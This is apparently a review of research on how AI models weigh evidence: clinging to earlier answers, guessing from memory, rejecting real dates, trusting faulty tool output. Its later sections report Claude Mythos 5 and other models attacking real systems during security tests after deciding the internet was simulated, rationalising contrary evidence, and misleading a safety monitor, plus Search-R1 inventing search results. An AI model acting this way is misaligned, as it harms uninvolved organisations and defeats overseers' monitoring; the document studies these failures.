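Science News calls it an open question how reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, would do on these tasks. gpt-oss-120b is a reasoning model, but its malformed output makes it a poor test. Later studies cover stronger models and also address whether an unused result would have changed the answer, which the graphs don't show.

In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) gave seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1, simulated organisms, each with 20 genes and one hidden fault. The agent could raise, lower or block genes in up to 31 experiments, and then had to name the fault before proposing a treatment. All the names were invented, so the models could not answer from memory. The researchers knew the whole network, so they could calculate the result of every experiment under every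 possible fault.

Opus 4.6 cured all 20 organisms of medium difficulty but named the fault in only 55%. This is possible because a treatment can work further down the chain of genes without correcting the cause. For organisms where experiments could distinguish the true fault from a rival explanation, agents ran at least one such experiment before answering in 91% of sessions. They named the right fault in only 30% of those sessions. The useful result usually came early, with a median of 16 experiments after it. However, some organisms had several rival explanations, and one result did not always rule out all of them.

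Gogleva and colleagues then looked for the step that failed. They gave all seven models the same 43 records of real sessions, cut off just before the diagnosis. When the models also received two candidate faults and the result that each one predicted for every experiment, they chose correctly 88% to 100% of the time. Without the predictions, they were correct 51% to 74% of the time. The models could therefore find and interpret the decisive result, but often couldn't work out what each fault predicted. Their replies had a limit of 1,024 tokens, which left little room to reason through a network of 20 genes.

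This suggests that an agent can read a result without seeing that it counts against its hypothesis, because it doesn't know what the hypothesis predicts. In a graph, that would look the same as ignoring the result. Agents that succeeded had usually tested the true cause in both directions. Agents named the fault in 71% of sessions in which they had both raised and lowered the true cause's activity, but in 4% of those in which they had done only one. They may have tested it more thoroughly because they already suspected it.

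Agents can also reach correct results through faulty reasoning. The paper *Position* studies agents that try to rediscover a known way of identifying particles in a physics simulation. It reports results that looked right but came from wrong reasoning in 4 of 20 runs with its main model and 4 of 8 with two others. The numbers are small, but the reasoning failed when conditions changed.

Models can also ignore their own results when they remember a different answer. Zhang and Li tested Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6, among others, on 18 questions about gene activity in single cells. When Zhang and Li edited the data to support a different answer, the models followed the data in only 61% of runs. In most of the runs where they kept the old answer, they never mentioned a conflict. On ten questions about genes, the Claude agents followed the reversed data in 58% of runs with the real gene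 names and in 93% when meaningless codes replaced the names. The agents could do the analysis, but when they saw familiar names, they often didn't change their answer to match the result.

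## Search agents that answer from memory or keep their first answer

An agent that keeps an old answer despite new data may be relying on its training or on the answer it has already given. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, isolated the second influence by giving models the same evidence with and without their own earlier wrong answer in the conversation. The weights, which hold what a model learned in training, were the same both times, so a consistent difference in the results must come from the earlier answer.

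### An earlier answer beside the evidence

The questions came from BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of 830 questions that each require several facts, with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. For each question, human annotators have marked the relevant documents and the "gold" documents, which contain the answer. Pagadala and colleagues first had four open models (Qwen3.5-35B, gpt-oss-120b, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano and Google's Gemma 4) answer every question without documents. When a model answered wrongly, they kept its answer as a hint for the later tests, which gave them 1,843 pairs of a model and a question.

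They then varied the evidence and the hint independently. The model received no passages, unhelpful passages on the right topic, passages from relevant documents that lacked the answer, or passages that included it. The hint was either absent or took one of three forms:

- an earlier turn in which the assistant called the wrong answer its best guess and added that it wasn't sure;
- an earlier turn in which the assistant stated the wrong answer flatly;
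- a message in which the user was "certain" of the wrong answer and asked the model to confirm it.

For each question and type of evidence, the model saw the same passages in the same order regardless of the hint. It had no search tool. The table gives the results, in percent, for passages that included the answer.

| Model | Correct: no hint | Correct: confident earlier answer | Correct: insistent user | Repeated the wrong answer: confident | Repeated the wrong answer: insistent user |
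|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 96.5 | 95.4 | 94.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 94.9 | 92.9 | 82.4 | 3.0 | 4.7 |
| Qwen3.5 | 93.7 | 93.7 | 90.2 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Nemotron | 73.2 | 57.2 | 40.3 | 27.5 | 49.1 |

A confident earlier answer lowered Nemotron's accuracy by 16.1 points and that of the other three models by at most two. The insistent user lowered Nemotron's accuracy by 32.9 points and gpt-oss's by 12.6. This kind of persistence is therefore not a general property of language models, at least when they are given a few pages of text that contain the right answer. Nemotron was also the least accurate of the four models without any hint.

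Nemotron mostly lost its correct answers by giving in to the hint. Of the 383 questions it had answered correctly without a hint, it returned to its old answer on 82 under the confident wording and on 166 when the user insisted. When the user insisted, gpt-oss lost 67 correct answers, but it agreed with the user in only 19 of those cases and said it could not determine the answer in 34. Some of those 34 replies may have been sensible reactions to a false claim, because the user had asked for confirmation and the scoring counts a refusal to confirm as abstention. They still left the user without the answer, which was in the passages.

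The insistent message differs from the other hints in its speaker, wording and request, so we can't tell from the table which of these caused the harm. A separate test with search agents suggests that the speaker alone matters little. When Pagadala and colleagues put the same hedged sentence in the user's turn and in the assistant's, the average difference in how often agents adopted it was zero, although the difference was seven points in one direction for Qwen3.5 and seven in the other for Nemotron.

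*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) had found a similar dependence on visible answers in older models. The Google DeepMind researchers asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then asked again, usually adding advice from a fictitious second model with a stated accuracy. Gemma changed its choice in 32.5% of cases when they hid its first answer and in 13.1% when they left it visible. It also lost more confidence after contrary advice than the adviser's stated accuracy justified. The same model can hold on to its own answer and overreact to disagreement, which fits the mixed effects of the insistent user.

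The earlier answer had much more influence when the passages did not contain the right one. With unhelpful passages and a confident hint, 81.8% of the replies that committed to an answer repeated the wrong one. The best reply to unhelpful passages is to abstain. Gemma did so on 383 questions when there was no hint. When its earlier answer was added to the conversation, it gave that answer again on 160 of them. Nemotron almost never abstained, with or without a hint.

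### From the results list to the answer

A search agent has to find the passage before the rest of its context can affect how it uses that passage. Pagadala and colleagues ran Qwen3.5 and Nemotron as agents on the same collection. Each search listed five pages, each with a title and a 500-character preview. The agent could open any page and had up to 20 rounds of tool use. A correction can fail at four stages: the agent may not find the page, may see it listed but not open it, may read it but keep the old answer, or may never give an answer.

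They tested the stages by intervening at different points, using 25 questions for Qwen3.5 and 26 for Nemotron. In one version, they put a gold page at the top of the first results list, where the agent still had to open it, and in another they put the decisive passage in the agent's instructions. In each pair of figures below, the first is without a hint and the second is with a hedged wrong hint.

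| | Qwen3.5 | Nemotron |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided: gold page appeared in the results | 44% / 44% | 42% / 31% |
| Unaided: agent opened a decisive source | 24% / 32% | 19% / 8% |
| Gold page listed first: agent opened a decisive source | 40% / 36% | 38% / 46% |
| Gain in accuracy from listing the page first, both hint conditions together | 22 points | 10 points |
| Gain in accuracy from delivering the passage, both hint conditions together | 57 points | 26 points |

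Even with a gold page at the top of the list, the agents opened a decisive source in fewer than half of the runs. Putting the decisive passage directly in the instructions helped much more. Part of that gain could come from adding any text to the instructions, so it is fairer to compare these runs with ones in which the agent received an irrelevant passage in the same place. By that comparison, the decisive passage raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 for Nemotron. The samples are small, and the interval for Nemotron runs from about 8 to 40 points.

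Nemotron gained less because it often failed to give a final answer. In 19 of its 51 completed runs with the decisive passage, it kept searching until it had used all 20 rounds, then returned an empty reply when asked for its answer. When it gave a readable answer, it was right in 21 of 26 cases. With the same passages and questions, but no tools and a request to answer at once, it was right 89% of the time. Access to a search tool therefore seems to have hurt it once it had the information it needed. However, the two set-ups also differed in other ways. For example, the passage was in the agent's instructions in the search runs but in the user's message in the test without tools.

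Some answers were counted as missing because the scoring program rejected answer lines in bold type. Accepting them would have given Nemotron four more correct answers. In a side test with a small Qwen model, all 800 answers were right, but the program rejected many because they ended with a source marker that the prompt had asked for. A wrong hint happened to make the marker more common, so it appeared to reduce the number of correct answers from 154 in 400 to none.

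In another comparison, on 100 questions, each search returned 20 results instead of five, and the wrong hint stayed in place. Accuracy rose by an estimated 0.5 points, with an interval from −5 to 6, and the agents opened gold pages no more often than before. The change would still have looked successful if judged by recall, the share of gold documents that appeared in the results, which rose by 8.6 points.

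Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, found an almost perfect correlation (0.99) between recall and accuracy across six agents on the same benchmark. The two results are compatible. Agents that write better queries are probably also better at reading what they find, so recall and accuracy rise together from one agent to the next, but a longer list raises recall without making an agent better at reading. Failure to find the document is still the most common obstacle. In five of the six agents, more than half of the errors occurred in runs that never retrieved a gold document.

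### A search tool that reports finding nothing

A search engine normally returns its best matches even if none of them is good, so the agent has to work out from the passages alone that the search failed. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) tested what agents do when the tool's output states that the search failed, in *Search Engines Never Say No*.

The experiment used 257 questions from Natural Questions and 300 from HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from two articles. The agents searched an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages. They answered each question once with the full index and once with an index from which the researchers had deleted the articles that held the answer and any other passage that mentioned it. A scan of all 266,969 passages shown to the agents in the second condition found none with the answer, so any correct answer in that condition must have come from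 memory.

With the ordinary tool, agents answered many of these questions wrongly, and 65% of the wrong answers contained words copied from an irrelevant passage. In the main alternative, the tool returned no passages, only a code, the message "No reliable results were found for this query", and a remark that the index might lack the information. The researchers knew which questions were unanswerable and triggered the message for exactly those. The table gives the percentage of unanswerable questions on which each agent abstained. The last two columns are averages over the two question sets.

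| Agent | Natural Questions: ordinary tool → message | HotpotQA: ordinary tool → message | Message that also suggests answering "unknown" | Ordinary tool, rule in the system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15 → 91 | 12 → 97 | 97 | 19 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21 → 100 | 41 → 100 | 100 | 42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16 → 34 | 41 → 80 | 81 | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5 → 7 | 9 → 21 | not fully tested | not tested |
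| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1 → 2 | 2 → 4 | 5 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 → 3 | 2 → 5 | 6 | 21 |
| Search-R1 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 1 | 5 | not tested |

For the two Qwen models and Haiku, the tool's message reduced wrong answers from 64.5% to 10.5% on average. These agents could recognise that they had no evidence, but only if the tool said so. Telling them in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) to answer "unknown" when the results held no supporting evidence made them abstain only eight percentage points more often, probably because they still had to judge the passages themselves.

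The wording of the message also mattered. Averaged over these three agents, a bare code or an empty list of results led to abstention on about 79% of questions, the explanation on 84%, and the explanation with a suggestion to try another query or answer "unknown" on 92%. For Haiku on Natural Questions, the suggestion doubled abstention, from 34% to 70%. A warning of low confidence placed above the usual passages achieved almost nothing, at 29% compared with 24% for the ordinary tool. The agents read the warning and answered from the passages anyway. (An agent that obeys its tools this readily is also exposed to tools that return wrong data.)

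Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, found the same dependence on an explicit signal when they had Gemini 2.5 Flash look up values such as account balances with a tool that never returned a usable one. The model never made up an answer or a false excuse when the tool reported an error, but it did in 45.3% of cases when the tool reported success and replaced the value with a redaction mark. Across all types of failure, the rate was 14.1%. It fell to 0.9% when the prompt required the model to declare the lookup "OK" or "FAILED" before answering.

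A real search engine can't detect its failures with certainty, so they have to be predicted. Chandradevan and colleagues tried a predictor based on the engine's relevance scores, set to raise few false alarms. It caught 16% of the unanswerable Natural Questions items and 37% of those from HotpotQA, and Qwen3-8B's abstention rate rose to only 26% on each. A language model that judged each passage caught 61% and 71%, but it also reported failure on roughly three in ten answerable questions, which an agent that follows these reports would leave unanswered.

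#### Invented search results

Search-R1, the agent that abstained least, is a Qwen2.5 model with seven billion parameters, trained to use a search engine. The message increased its searches from about three per question to about five, but it still answered. In 72% of the runs that ended in a wrong answer after such messages, its reasoning described a finding that no search had returned. After four searches in a row found nothing, it wrote "I found out that the father of Laertes is Polonius." That is true of the Laertes in *Hamlet*, so the model probably produced it from memory and presented it as a search result.

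### Claude's answers from memory

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 also kept answering, but with much better results. After the message, they were right on 39% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 5% for Search-R1. They were wrong on 43%, abstained on 3%, and mostly gave no final answer on the rest. So when they did answer, they were right slightly less than half the time. (The researchers scored answers by matching text, which counts some correct answers as wrong.)

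Answering from memory is not clearly a fault under the standard instructions. The system prompt told the agents to answer using the search tool and to write "unknown" if they could not answer. A model that remembers the answer can answer, and writing "unknown" would withhold something useful. If a library's catalogue turned up nothing, people would rarely object to a librarian giving them a date from memory, provided the librarian told them it was from memory.

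The final answer carried no notice that the search had failed. The prompt required a last line of a few words, which looks the same whether the answer came from a page or from memory. Chandradevan and colleagues don't report whether the models disclosed the failed search in the text above it. A user who wanted sourced answers, or a program that read only the last line, would have received right and wrong answers in almost equal numbers, with no way to tell them apart. Giving the remembered answer and adding that the search had found no support for it would have avoided most of the problem, but the format had no room for that addition.

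The models' response to the rule in the system prompt is stronger evidence against them. Under the rule, the models "must answer unknown rather than guess" without supporting evidence, yet Sonnet 5.5 abstained on only 14% of the questions and Opus 5.5 on 21%. On Natural Questions, the rule raised Opus's abstention rate by 21 points, but its rate of correct answers fell by 19 points and its rate of wrong answers by only two. On balance, the added abstentions mostly replaced correct answers, so a developer who adds such a rule to reduce errors may mainly lose correct answers.

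These questions are also unusually easy to answer from memory, because they come from public benchmarks about Wikipedia, which a large model has probably seen in training. Answering from memory would produce far fewer correct answers on a company's internal records. When a model should be free to use its memory depends partly on how much weight an observation deserves.

Searching can make a model worse at recognising that a question has no answer, even when nothing is missing from the index. *HopRefusalBench* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 889 questions that each contained a flaw hidden in a chain of otherwise sound steps. The flaw was a false premise, an unknowable answer or too little detail. The best model declined for the right reason on 42.9% of the questions. Nine of the ten did worse with a search tool than without one, with DeepSeek V4 Pro falling from 31.6%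 to 17.0%. The researchers switched off the models' extended reasoning and gave no instruction about declining, so the figures may understate what the models can do.

### Why a reward for exact answers discourages abstention

Search-R1's behaviour follows from its training by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the behaviour that earns reward becomes more likely. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gave a reward of 1 if the final answer matched the reference answer exactly and 0 otherwise. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $p$ on average, while "unknown" earns 0, the same as a wrong answer. Any guess with some chance of being right therefore earns more on average than abstaining, even when every search has failed.

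Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, make the same argument about benchmarks, most of which also score answers as simply right or wrong. If a wrong answer instead costs $\lambda$ points, the average reward for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\lambda$$

which is positive only if

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With a penalty of $\lambda = 0$ for a mistake, the confidence threshold for answering is zero, as in Search-R1's training. With $\lambda = 1$ the model should answer only if it is more likely right than wrong, and with $\lambda = 3$ only if it is at least 75% sure. A threshold of $t$ requires a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ points. Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state the threshold in the question, so that a model can use it to decide whether to guess.

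The formula also helps judge whether answering from memory is worthwhile. At the Claude 5.5 models' average success rate, it is worthwhile if the harm from a wrong answer is less than about 0.9 times the benefit of a right one. For Search-R1, abstaining is better even if the harm is only a tenth of the benefit. These thresholds use average success rates, so a model that could tell which of its memories were reliable would do better by answering only from those than by always answering or always abstaining.

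Yang, Zeng and Li (2026), in *EchoSpec*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with Search-R1's method and tested it on questions whose evidence they had deleted. The prompt permitted abstention, but within 100 training steps the model's abstention rate fell from 47% to between 3% and 14% in three separate runs. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found the same side effect outside search. Standard training could cut a model's refusals of unanswerable maths problems by more than 80%. Making such problems 10% of the training data restored much of the lost behaviour.

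Search-R1's near-zero abstention rate is partly due to its prompt, which never mentions that it may decline. When Yang and colleagues added permission to decline, the released model abstained on 36.6% of questions with deleted evidence and 30.2% with the evidence intact, so its abstentions depended little on whether the evidence existed. Training made the models decline less often, but the untrained models were also poor at judging when to decline. Their abstention rates with and without the evidence differed by only five to ten points.

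Rewarding a model for abstaining can also make it abstain too often. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave a fixed reward of 0.05 for abstaining, a twentieth of the reward for a correct answer, and a model trained from scratch abstained 99.9% of the time. One likely reason is that the training method rescales rewards across several attempts at the same question. Yang and colleagues show that when every attempt either abstains or fails, a tiny advantage for abstaining has the same effect after rescaling as a large one. Early in training, a model fails most questions, so it quickly learns to abstain. Zhang and colleagues got better results by first training the model on examples of searching, then giving larger rewards for abstaining on questions it usually got wrong. The share of its answers that were correct rose from 55.9% to 66.2%, while the share of all questions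 it answered correctly fell from 55.2% to 52.9%.

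## Models that took real evidence for fake

Most of the models described so far ignored evidence without comment, but a model can also discuss the evidence and conclude that it was made up. The best-known example comes from Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, who tried Google's Gemini 3 on 17 November 2025, the day before its release.

### A model that rejected the date

Karpathy told Gemini that it was 2025, and the model replied that he was trying to trick it. Its training data ended in 2024, according to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*. He then showed it news articles, Wikipedia entries and Google image results. Gemini replied that he had made them with generative AI, and pointed to small details in the thumbnails as "dead giveaways". In his own account, quoted in *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, Karpathy adds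 that he had forgotten to turn on the search tool. He also thought he had an early version of the model with an outdated system prompt.

Once he turned search on, Gemini looked up the news and reversed itself. It confirmed the date and the headlines he had given it, including a delay to the game Grand Theft Auto VI, and wrote, "My internal clock was wrong."

The search results contained much the same information as the articles, but the information no longer came through the user. It makes sense to trust search results more than screenshots, because anyone can forge a screenshot and few users can control what a search engine returns. Gemini's "dead giveaways" of forgery are harder to defend, because the images were genuine and it was finding signs that fitted a conclusion it had already reached.

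This was a single conversation, but *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* also quotes a user whose coding sessions often included doubts about the date, even after web searches. Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about AI, asked Gemini to edit her work. The system prompt gave the correct date, but Gemini's reasoning treated the newsletter as fiction set in the future, which left little reason to check its facts. The reply contained ordinary editing suggestions and no sign of this, so she could have learned of it only from the reasoning.

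This problem predates Gemini 3. In April 2025, a user reported in *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* that the model had attributed dates in 2025 to a faulty computer clock. When challenged, it apologised but then described April 2025 as "only about a year from now". *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a post from 2026, describes Gemini still treating current news as hypothetical even when it could search, though it usually reached a reasonable answer.

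News from after a model's training can look invented to the model. People use every model after its training ends, often for a year or more, so a model should assume that the date is later than anything in its training data. Gemini instead treated the last period in its training data as the present.

### Claude models in a test with an open connection

The incidents Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026 had far more serious consequences. They occurred in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice system and retrieve secret information. The prompt said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In four incidents, Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems.

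Of the four models, only Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model mistook real systems for simulated ones. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had found a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. An early version of Opus 4.6 made a similar assumption and never described its surroundings as simulated.

Mythos 5 planned to publish a harmful software package on a public site. When it ran into the site's bot protection, it wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet" and that publishing there would not be acceptable if the site were real. One step later it decided that the internet was probably simulated. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives two of the model's reasons. Mythos 5 did not recognise the genuine organisations that certified its connections as secure. Like Gemini, it also took the correct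 date on the computers' clocks, which showed the year 2026, as a sign of staging. When security companies later installed the package to inspect it, Mythos 5 described them as scripted actors in the exercise.

The research model spent about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet was real. Some results did suggest a simulation, such as replies that seemed too fast to have crossed a real network. The model concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of the whole internet, and speculated that the copy's date had been set in the future.

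To check for bias, Anthropic showed each tool output to a fresh copy of the same model, without the rest of the run, and asked whether the output came from a real system. The table compares the percentages for those answers with the percentages for what the models wrote during the incidents.

| Reading of the evidence | Mythos 5, after reaching the internet | Research model, while testing its surroundings |
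|---|---|---|
| Real, when shown alone | 79 | 66 |
| Real, during the incident | 1 | 31 |
| Simulated, during the incident | 72 | 38 |
| Ambiguous, during the incident | not counted separately | 24 |
| No view stated, during the incident | 27 | 7 |

We would expect some of this gap even from unbiased models. The fresh copies had not read that there was no internet access, and they were asked a question that Mythos 5 often didn't raise. The research model's figures are a fairer comparison because that model did raise the question.

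For Mythos 5, the change over time is more informative. Anthropic cut off the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model settled on its plan, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. That share fell to around 15% by step 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package, near step 1,400. Signs that the internet was real accumulated throughout, so a model that merely started with a strong prior should have acknowledged the possibility more often over time. The model's own statements that everything was simulated also accumulated, and it may have been relying on those.

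Anthropic also reran the models from points within the incidents after editing what they had seen. When the edits added stronger signs of a real system just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, the share of reruns in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45% of reruns, about as often as before. Only a line in the tool output explicitly stating that the host was on the public internet stopped it from using that route, and in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated site to use instead. So doubt about whether the evidence was real can't fully explain why Mythos 5 carried on.

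The research model's actions were more closely connected to what it wrote about its surroundings. In the original run, it eventually recognised a real company's name and stopped. When the researchers replayed that moment, it stopped within ten steps in only 5.5% of reruns. It stopped every time when they inserted a statement into its reasoning that the company was real, and never when they inserted one that the internet was simulated.

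#### From operational failure to biased reasoning

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", since the prompt had misled the models. In September, it revised that judgment and named two faults in the models themselves. One was biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other was recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic was most concerned about Mythos 5, but found that all the models had kept to their assigned task and had not tried to hide their actions.

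It is unclear whether Mythos 5 recognized that the system was real. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when told that the operators would not read its reply, compared with 13% otherwise. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into words sometimes produced descriptions of a real system while Mythos 5 was writing about a simulated one. These tools can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats the results as weak evidence.

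The model's explanation also misled a second model. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems uses a Claude model to look for dangerous behavior. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read Mythos 5's reasoning, and about half when it couldn't.

### Where the suspicion came from

Gemini's belief about the date came from training and conflicted with evidence in its context. The Claude models' belief that they had no internet access came from the developer's instructions in the prompt, so the conflict was mainly within the context, between those instructions and later tool outputs. More recent training would have given Gemini a better idea of the date, at least for a while, but it would not have corrected the false prompt given to the Claude models.

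A correct prompt might not have been enough either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident in tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still took unauthorised actions online.

Training may also have made the Claude models more inclined to believe the prompt. Many of their training tasks used imitation websites and programs, which Anthropic suggests could bias models towards assuming a simulation whenever they are unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated, which was true. These excuses became less common during training, so the training did not obviously reward them, and Anthropic found no single cause. Blair similarly guessed that too much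 training on tests had made Gemini expect tests everywhere.

Some suspicion is reasonable in a model that people often test with invented material. CL-bench contains the laws of a country that doesn't exist, and the memory tests by Poikarayil and colleagues include the false claim that Thomas Kyd wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*. Designers of security exercises add realistic details on purpose, so such details are weak evidence that a target is real. No amount of realism can rule out a perfect copy, which would look the same as the original.

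But a perfect copy was itself implausible. Replicating the entire internet would be an enormous project, while one wrong setting can leave a test machine connected by mistake. The research model's reasoning covered the evidence at length but gave too little weight to how likely each explanation was beforehand.

### How often models suspect a test

Models can usually distinguish tests from real use when asked. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models 746 records of conversations and agent runs, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They measured how reliably each model rated the test records as more test-like, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and newer models from the same company did better. The ratings depended on more than whether the material was invented. In a separate comparison, six models judged real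 conversations, and all six rated those with Claude as less test-like than those with GPT or Gemini models, mainly because of the style of the replies.

Models voice such suspicions much less often when nobody asks. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found that models mentioned being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of traditional alignment tests, but in only 0.018% of real traffic. In the real conversations that a separate detector mistook for tests, users were mostly trying out the model informally or asking for help with schoolwork. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) found rates of voiced suspicion below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models. Suspicion was rarer when the cue under study came from a tool (0.9%) than from the user (2.7%), which fits Gemini's greater trust in its search results.

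These figures include only suspicion that models state in writing. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites UK AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions. The true rate of suspicion in ordinary use could therefore be well above 0.018%.

#### Effects on behavior

A model that suspects a test may behave better or worse, depending on the kind of test it suspects. Google DeepMind's *Models May Behave Worse When Eval Aware* examined Gemini in staged situations, such as one in which a clinic needs complete patient records for an audit but some data are missing. Gemini acted unethically less often when it described the situation as a trap or a safety test, and more often when it described it as a puzzle or a simulation without consequences. The study did not show that these descriptions caused the behavior.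 Still, the worse behavior in supposed puzzles and simulations resembles the Claude incidents, in which the models were working on an actual puzzle and dismissed signs that their actions had begun to affect the real world.

A model's statements about its surroundings can also be inconsistent. In simulations that UK AISI ran after its own incident, models often called the same services real at one point and simulated at another, according to *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), which covers the institute's tests of a newer OpenAI model, describes cases where GPT-6 Astra attacked a target it had earlier described as probably real. The model sometimes found real flaws in the simulation, but it also reported flaws that were not there, much as Gemini had with Karpathy's images.

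When Anthropic recreated the exercise as a simulation, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action in 31% and 33% of runs, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so only after writing that the situation was fake. Since it was fake this time, the test can't show how they would treat evidence that a system is real.

### The costs of being wrong

A model that takes the real world for a simulation may damage the systems of people who never agreed to take part, while the opposite mistake may lead it to abandon a harmless exercise and get a lower score. The first mistake is so much worse that even a small chance that the target is real can be reason enough to stop. When a date is in dispute, though, a model can usually say that it is unsure and answer on the user's assumption.

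In one follow-up, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was continuing, it lowered the figure to between 1% and 2% and called the earlier one "a lazy hedge". Across similar exchanges, it withdrew its admission of possible harm 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back its actions only 7% of the time.

After Anthropic changed the research model's instructions to say that it could end a broken task without penalty, the model quit within four turns of losing its original target in every rerun. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to quit eight times during its incident, but the command for ending the task did not work.

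## Agents that believe faulty tool output

In the Claude incidents, models explained away accurate tool output. Agents also accept tool output that is wrong, and how often they do so depends on how the tool fails. *Tools Fail* (2024), an early study that gave models a broken calculator, calls errors without a message "silent" and notes that most tool failures are silent.

### A total from half the rows

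Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four agents 30 tasks involving real files, databases and a local web server. In each run, their software made the tool fail in one of nine ways at a chosen call. Every task had a known answer and another way to reach it.

In one task, an agent had to report total revenue, but the tool returned only half of the rows. The agent reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00". The true total was $48,750, so the missing rows held about a third of the revenue. The agent had added the returned numbers correctly, so neither checking its arithmetic nor comparing its answer with the tool's output would have exposed the error. To detect it, the agent needed to know how many rows to expect.

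The table gives the results of 2,100 runs in percent, first by agent and then for some of the faults.

| Runs | Correct | Honest failure | Wrong or unsupported answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.9 | 55.2 | 25.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33.0 | 48.4 | 18.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9 | 18.1 | 19.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 67.6 | 26.9 | 5.5 |
| Truncated or degraded data | 39.5 | 22.2 | 38.3 |
| Malformed output | 55.6 | 28.1 | 16.4 |
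| Permission denied | 6.6 | 78.1 | 15.3 |
| Login required | 33.3 | 53.4 | 13.2 |
| Database locked | 55.3 | 38.6 | 6.1 |

An honest failure is a run in which the agent says the data are unavailable or gives no result. Kaynar and colleagues call the wrong answers fabrications, but that is too strong for the revenue case, where the agent invented nothing. Some of the wrong answers may also be mistakes the agents would have made with working tools. However, the 38.3% for truncated data is probably too low, because in nearly a third of those runs the fault never occurred or left the data unchanged.

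A further experiment kept the faulty call the same and varied only its output. Agents gave wrong answers in 35.2% of runs when the call returned misleading partial data, 19.8% when it returned a valid but empty result, and 16.0% when it returned a message that the data were unavailable. DeepSeek's rate fell from 25% with partial data to zero with the message, while the smallest Llama model's rate fell only from 37% to 33%.

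Kaynar and colleagues conclude that agents accept damaged data when they first receive it and build an answer on it, which they call silent ingestion. They also report that agents that retried a failing call at least three times gave wrong answers in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that retried at most once. This comparison is weaker evidence because it counts only retries of calls that visibly failed. A truncated result doesn't visibly fail, so runs with truncated data tend to fall in the low-retry group whatever the agent does. Repeating the call would have returned degraded data again anyway.

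An instruction never to make up values lowered the overall rate of wrong answers from 17.3% to 13.7%, but with truncated data the rate rose from 38% to 40%. An agent can't report missing data it hasn't noticed. A stronger model that supervised the agent, partly by checking its numbers against the tool outputs in code, cut wrong answers to 10.8% overall and raised correct ones from 45.6% to 56.3%. With truncated data, it cut wrong answers only to 32.1%. The supervisor stepped in only after an error had appeared, and it never acted in 224 of the 324 runs with truncated data.

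### What agents notice

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured separately whether agents notice a fault and whether they finish the task. Six models worked in simulated services such as travel booking and share trading. In some runs the tool gave an explicit error (a timeout, a missing tool or a renamed parameter). In others it returned a wrong value in the usual format, for example a number off by 20% to 60% or a list with one item missing.

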